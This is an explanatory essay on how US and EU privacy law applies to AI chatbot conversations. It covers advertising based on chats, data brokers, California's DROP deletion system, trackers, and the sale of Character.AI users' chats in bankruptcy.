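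If OpenAI sold chats to advertisers, the FTC could charge it with deception, because OpenAI has promised never to do so. Unfairness is harder to prove, and a judge initially dismissed the FTC's unfairness case against Kochava. A company that openly explains its ad targeting, and causes no injury that the FTC can demonstrate, may break neither rule. The FTC generally can't seek a fine for a first violation of Section 5, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company violates that order.

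Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, doubts that privacy promises always affect people's choices. Speaking for himself and not the Commission, he argued in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026) that people often treat privacy as secondary to price or function, so a false statement about it may be less likely to be material. He made an exception for products that advertise privacy as a core feature.

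His argument fits assistants less well than most products. A promise can be material because it changes what people do, and a promise of privacy can change what they type into an assistant. The women Kaleva and colleagues interviewed mostly accepted the privacy risk of using a chatbot, except when asking about abortion.

The FTC has asked AI companies about privacy in two inquiries. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's owner, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how the companies use or share personal information from conversations. The orders are part of a study and do not accuse the companies of wrongdoing.

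The second inquiry could lead to a lawsuit. In October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. An agency spokesperson confirmed this to CBS News for *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas mainly concern safety incidents but also cover marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). The FTC could compare the marketing materials with the privacy policies to look for broken promises, though nothing public suggests that advertising is a focus.

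### When a broker sells a profile

In most of the United States, a broker can legally sell the fact that a named woman is pregnant. The Fair Credit Reporting Act restricts files that companies use for decisions about credit, insurance or jobs, but it does not cover most marketing profiles.

In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, proposed to bring more brokers under that law. A broker that sold people's incomes or credit histories would have counted as a credit bureau however the buyer planned to use the data, and so could no longer have sold it for marketing. The regulator withdrew the proposal in May 2025. The Duke team's files on members of the armed forces included credit ratings, which the rule might have kept out of such sales.

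Congress acted on the danger that the Duke study set out to test. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 bars brokers from giving sensitive data about Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to anyone those countries control. In February 2026 the FTC sent 13 brokers letters reminding them of the law, according to Mufarrige. But a broker can obey the law only if it finds out who the buyer is, and when the Duke team bought data through a .asia domain, no seller established who was behind it.

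The act applies only to companies that sell data they didn't collect directly from the people concerned. An AI company that sold its own users' chats to a Chinese company would therefore not be covered, even though the act lists private messages as sensitive data. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 does cover companies' own customer data, but mainly large collections of certain kinds, such as health, financial and location records.

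California goes much further. Under its Consumer Privacy Act, a company "sells" personal data when it makes the data available to a third party for money or anything else of value. A cot shop that gives its customer records to a broker in return for free market research has sold those records. The act also covers "sharing", which means passing data to a third party for ads based on what someone does across different companies' services. This counts as sharing even if the company gets nothing in return. People can order a company to stop both selling and sharing their data.

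Californians could also ask companies to delete their data, but this right was of little use against brokers. People rarely know which brokers have a file on them, as Privacy Rights Clearinghouse explains in *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here*. The state's Delete Act of 2023 therefore created a single request that reaches every registered broker. Three other states regulate brokers, but only California has such a system, according to Mondaq's *Is Your Business a Data Broker?*.

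The system, called DROP, opened to the public in January 2026. It uses the same matching method as the brokers, as CalPrivacy explains in *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026). If the woman who wants a pram enters her email address, DROP hashes it and adds the hash to a list. Since 1 August, each broker has had to download the list, hash its own records in the same way and delete any matching records within 45 days.

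Brokers repeat this process every 45 days, so one that buys her details again must delete them again. They also can't sell or share new information about her. But a broker that knows her only by an old email address or her phone's advertising ID won't find a match unless she has entered that too. Brokers can refuse a request when a legal exemption applies, though they must report how many they refused and under which exemption.

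More than 300,000 people had signed up for California's data deletion platform by June, according to CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026), and more than 450,000 by about August, according to Manatt's *California's First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live*. The August figure is a little over 1% of Californians.

These figures are hard to compare with the brokers' earlier reports. Most brokers had received few requests, but the location company Cuebiq reported 26 million deletions in 2024. Cuebiq told Bloomberg Government that the number included advertising opt-outs and requests passed on by its partners. Sign-ups also don't measure how many records brokers have found and deleted. Brokers don't have to undergo audits until 2028.

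A broker that fails to process deletion requests faces a fine of $200 per person per day, so one that ignored all 450,000 requests could owe $90 million for a single day. Actual fines have been far smaller. In September 2026 CalPrivacy announced a $36,400 fine against a Virginia broker that had registered late, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. That equals 182 days at the $200 daily rate for failing to register.

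CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* lists Delete Act orders against six companies from January through August 2026. Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker* reports that one of them, an Iowa broker, had allegedly also demanded unnecessary information from people who wanted to opt out. It is hard to predict from these cases how the agency will treat brokers that ignore DROP, because the duty to delete had only just begun.

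DROP doesn't delete anything from ChatGPT. ChatGPT users deal with OpenAI directly, so OpenAI isn't a broker of their chats, and they have to ask the company to delete them.

In the European Union, a broker needs a legal basis before it handles someone's data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) accepts several, including consent and a company's "legitimate interest", if the person's own interests don't outweigh it. For health data, a broker that sells marketing profiles would normally need explicit consent. It must also usually tell people within a month that it has their data, and stop using it for direct marketing if they object. The EU therefore puts more of the burden on the broker than California does, but it has no equivalent of DROP that lets people reach hundreds of brokers at once.

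### When a tracker receives a chat title

If an assistant's website sends Meta the title "Resigning over a hostile manager" and Meta can use it for advertising, the assistant's owner has probably shared or sold the title under California law. The owner must then give the payroll manager a way to opt out and respect any automatic opt-out signal from his browser. But if a contract he will never see limits the recipient to counting visits on the owner's behalf, the law treats the recipient as a service provider, and the owner has neither sold nor shared the title.

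California's opt-out also comes too late for any title that the site sends before he uses it.

An older state law, the California Invasion of Privacy Act, may offer more protection. Passed in 1967 to stop phone tapping, it bans outsiders from reading a message in transit without the consent of everyone involved. People can sue for $5,000 per violation. Courts disagree about whether a tracker is an outsider or a tool of the website that installed it. A lawsuit over a chat title could be stronger than one over an ordinary page address, because the title summarises what somebody wrote.

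EU law requires consent before most tracking begins. Under the ePrivacy Directive, a company must get a person's consent before storing information on their device or reading information from it, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person has requested. A cookie that keeps a user logged in needs no consent, but one that helps Meta choose ads does.

Oliveira and colleagues assessed the trackers on nine assistants under both this directive and the GDPR, and notified the companies and data protection authorities. Some trackers stayed active after the researchers refused cookies, which would break the law unless those trackers were strictly necessary. Spain's data protection authority has asked for an EU-level review of chatbot trackers. That review could settle whether the services that Anthropic and others class as necessary really are, but the request is not a finding that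 any company broke the law.

Even when people give consent, it isn't always valid. Many European websites use a system run by IAB Europe, an advertising trade body, to record people's choices in a cookie banner and pass them to ad companies as a string of characters. In 2022 Belgium's data protection authority fined IAB Europe €250,000. The authority found, among other things, that the banners' descriptions were too vague for people to understand what they were agreeing to.

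IAB Europe argued that it only wrote the standard and wasn't responsible for the data. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the string is personal data when a company can link it to an identifier such as an IP address, and that IAB Europe can share responsibility for how the system records people's choices. In May 2025 a Brussels court applied this ruling. It annulled the original decision on procedural grounds but upheld the fine.

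The Brussels court also found that IAB Europe wasn't jointly responsible for what ad companies afterwards do with the data in real-time bidding. If a losing bidder keeps a viewer's location, a regulator has to pursue that bidder. Some bid requests go to dozens of companies, so enforcing the rules this way is much harder than bringing a single case against the trade body.

### When a bankrupt company sells its chats

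American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data, but the restriction depends on the company's privacy policy. If the policy rules out transferring personal data to outsiders, the company can sell the data only in a way that fits the policy, or with the court's approval after a consumer privacy ombudsman has been appointed. A company with a looser policy can argue that it doesn't need an ombudsman.

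Companies have repeatedly made this argument. The cryptocurrency lender Celsius said that selling the financial data of about 600,000 customers would comply with its policy, according to *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy* (2025). The genetic testing company 23andMe also initially planned to proceed without an ombudsman, according to White and Williams' *Data for Sale*. But the court appointed one, and the buyer agreed to let customers keep deleting their data.

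Character.AI also says its policy permits the transfer. In October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). By 30 November the court had ordered the appointment, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The ombudsman must report before any sale of the data, but can only advise the judge.

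The law is also poorly suited to conversations with chatbots. Its definition of personal data dates from 2005 and covers names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details, along with other information that would lead someone to contact or identify a person. This works well for a shop's customer list, but a confession to a chatbot can identify no one and still be far more sensitive than an address.

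California law also offers little help, because it doesn't count a transfer of data as a "sale" when the buyer takes over all or part of the business in a bankruptcy. The new owner must notify people before using their data in ways that clearly conflict with the promises they originally received, but it doesn't need new consent to take over their chats.

The 42 attorneys general who objected to the Character.AI sale point out that the company's policy also told users "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Under the terms they challenged, the buyer could resell the data and wouldn't have to follow the old policy or honour deletion requests, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The attorneys general argue that bankruptcy doesn't release a company from other privacy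 laws, such as the federal ban on disclosing the data of children under 13 without a parent's permission.

The law firm Spencer Fane similarly warns in *The New Distressed Asset* that a bankruptcy sale may not override duties under the GDPR or California law, and that a buyer could face enforcement if the original collection or the transfer was illegal. That risk gives a careful buyer a reason to ask for less data. If a careless buyer already has a user's chats, the user would have to rely on a regulator to act.

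### When the chat never leaves the company

Suppose a college that trains electricians wants to reach people about to leave their jobs. It could buy a payroll manager's details from a broker that labels him a "likely career changer". In California, he could opt out of the sale and use DROP, the state's deletion platform, to make the broker delete his record. Or the college could pay OpenAI to show him an ad, which OpenAI might choose based on a chat he had last month. OpenAI wouldn't give the college his chat or his name, so it wouldn't be selling his data under California law.

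OpenAI wouldn't be "sharing" his data either, because that term covers only ads based on someone's activity with other companies, and he wrote the chat on OpenAI's own service. Many other states let people opt out of "targeted advertising," but their laws similarly exclude ads based on activity on a company's own sites and apps. OpenAI's data terms for advertisers list 20 states with general privacy laws. Under those terms, the laws affect what advertisers can upload and how OpenAI treats people who opt out. They regulate OpenAI's use of its own chats much less.

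Transfers of personal data deserve stricter rules because every extra copy can leak, as Gravy's location records did. But some harms don't require a transfer. Facebook showed job ads mostly to men without sharing its data, and a lender could advertise to someone at a desperate moment without learning their name.

American law limits these uses, most strictly for health data. Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force since 2024, requires consent to collect health data unless the company needs it to provide something the person has asked for. It defines "collect" to include inferring or processing data. A company needs to use the payroll manager's insomnia to give him advice about sleep, but not to choose an ad for him a month later, so on a plain reading it would need his consent for the ad. He could sue if the company didn't get it, which most state privacy laws don't allow. Selling his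 health data would require a separate signed authorisation, which expires after a year.

Maryland's law, which took effect in October 2025, covers more kinds of sensitive data, including religion and sexual orientation. Companies may use such data only when strictly necessary for a product or service the person requested, and may not sell it at all. California requires companies to limit their use of sensitive data only if a person asks, and the right to ask doesn't apply if the company isn't using the data to infer things about that person.

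Most of what the payroll manager wrote isn't sensitive in this legal sense. His $14,000 in savings, his plan to resign and his fear of being too old to retrain could be useful to an advertiser, and none of these laws clearly stops an assistant from using them. But California's regulations require companies to use data in ways people would reasonably expect. The state could argue that nobody who wrote to ChatGPT before February 2026 expected ads based on those chats, though that argument gets weaker as people get used to the ads.

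The FTC can also act against a company that applies a looser privacy policto data it collected under a stricter one. It brought such a case in 2004 against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. An AI company could face the same charge if its policy ruled out advertising and it later used chats collected under that policy for ads without asking users.

OpenAI plans to ask Europeans for consent before it uses their earlier chats to personalise ads, and European law probably leaves it little choice. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Meta couldn't rely on legitimate interest to show personalised ads to users who hadn't consented. In October 2024, in a case that the privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought against Meta, the court added that a platform can't use all the personal data it holds for advertising without limits on how long it keeps the data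 or what kinds it uses. So even with consent, OpenAI couldn't use everything a person had ever typed to personalise ads.

The law is less settled on ads based on the current chat. OpenAI relies on legitimate interest for these ads, and for measuring ads and reporting the results to advertisers. As Cornelißen notes, this is the company's own view of the law, and no regulator or court had endorsed it by the end of August. A single chat can be as revealing as a month of browsing, which weakens the claim that an ad based on it hardly affects the user's privacy. If the chat reveals an illness, legitimate interest isn't enough. OpenAI's rule against ads in such chats reduces this problem, as long as its software recognises those chats. Because an Irish company is responsible for European users' data, Ireland's regulator would normally lead any investigation.

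The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiles that use sensitive data about subjects such as health, religion or sexual orientation, even if the user consents. It also bans them from showing ads based on profiling to users they know are children.

These bans may not cover ads inside an assistant. The act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public at their request. Instagram clearly fits, so Meta couldn't use a European's chat about depression to choose an ad there. But ChatGPT doesn't spread private conversations to the public, and letting users share links to chats may not be enough to make the whole service a platform. Treating ChatGPT's search function as a search engine wouldn't by itself make the two bans apply, because they apply to platforms. The GDPR would still apply, but it allows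 a company to use sensitive data with the user's explicit consent.

### The case against tighter rules

In his March speech, Mufarrige cited evidence that people benefit from behavioural advertising and personalisation. Korganbekova and Zuber found that shoppers returned fewer products when a site offered personalised recommendations, and that personalisation nearly doubled the revenue of small and niche sellers. He also cited a review's conclusion that a personalised campaign helped California double enrolment in food stamps. On this view, a rule requiring consent for every use of a chat could block helpful uses as well as harmful ones.

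Another argument is that people don't seem to value privacy much. Mufarrige points to research in which people gave up personal information for small payments, or were willing to pay only a little to protect it. The small share of Californians who have used DROP, which is free, might seem to support this.

But people can't put a sensible price on a practice they have never heard of. Most British chatbot users in a survey by Malki and colleagues hadn't heard of companies selling insights from chats to advertisers. DROP's low take-up may also reflect how few people know what a data broker is. The studies of personalisation compare more targeting with less, so they don't show that advertisers need the most sensitive facts. A pram maker can reach the woman through her question about prams without OpenAI using what she once wrote about a miscarriage.

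The industry's concern about competition is harder to dismiss. Beales and Stivers argue, in a paper Mufarrige also cites, that small firms need data from others to find customers, whereas large ones can rely on data from their own services. Strict rules on transfers could therefore strengthen the largest platforms. That is a good reason not to tighten those rules, but it is also a reason to regulate how companies use data internally. If California makes it hard for a small ad network to learn that someone is expecting a child, but lets OpenAI and Meta use the same fact from their own chats, advertisers have another reason to buy from them. A rule on how any company may use that fact would avoid this advantage, though small firms would find it harder to afford the lawyers and software needed to comply.
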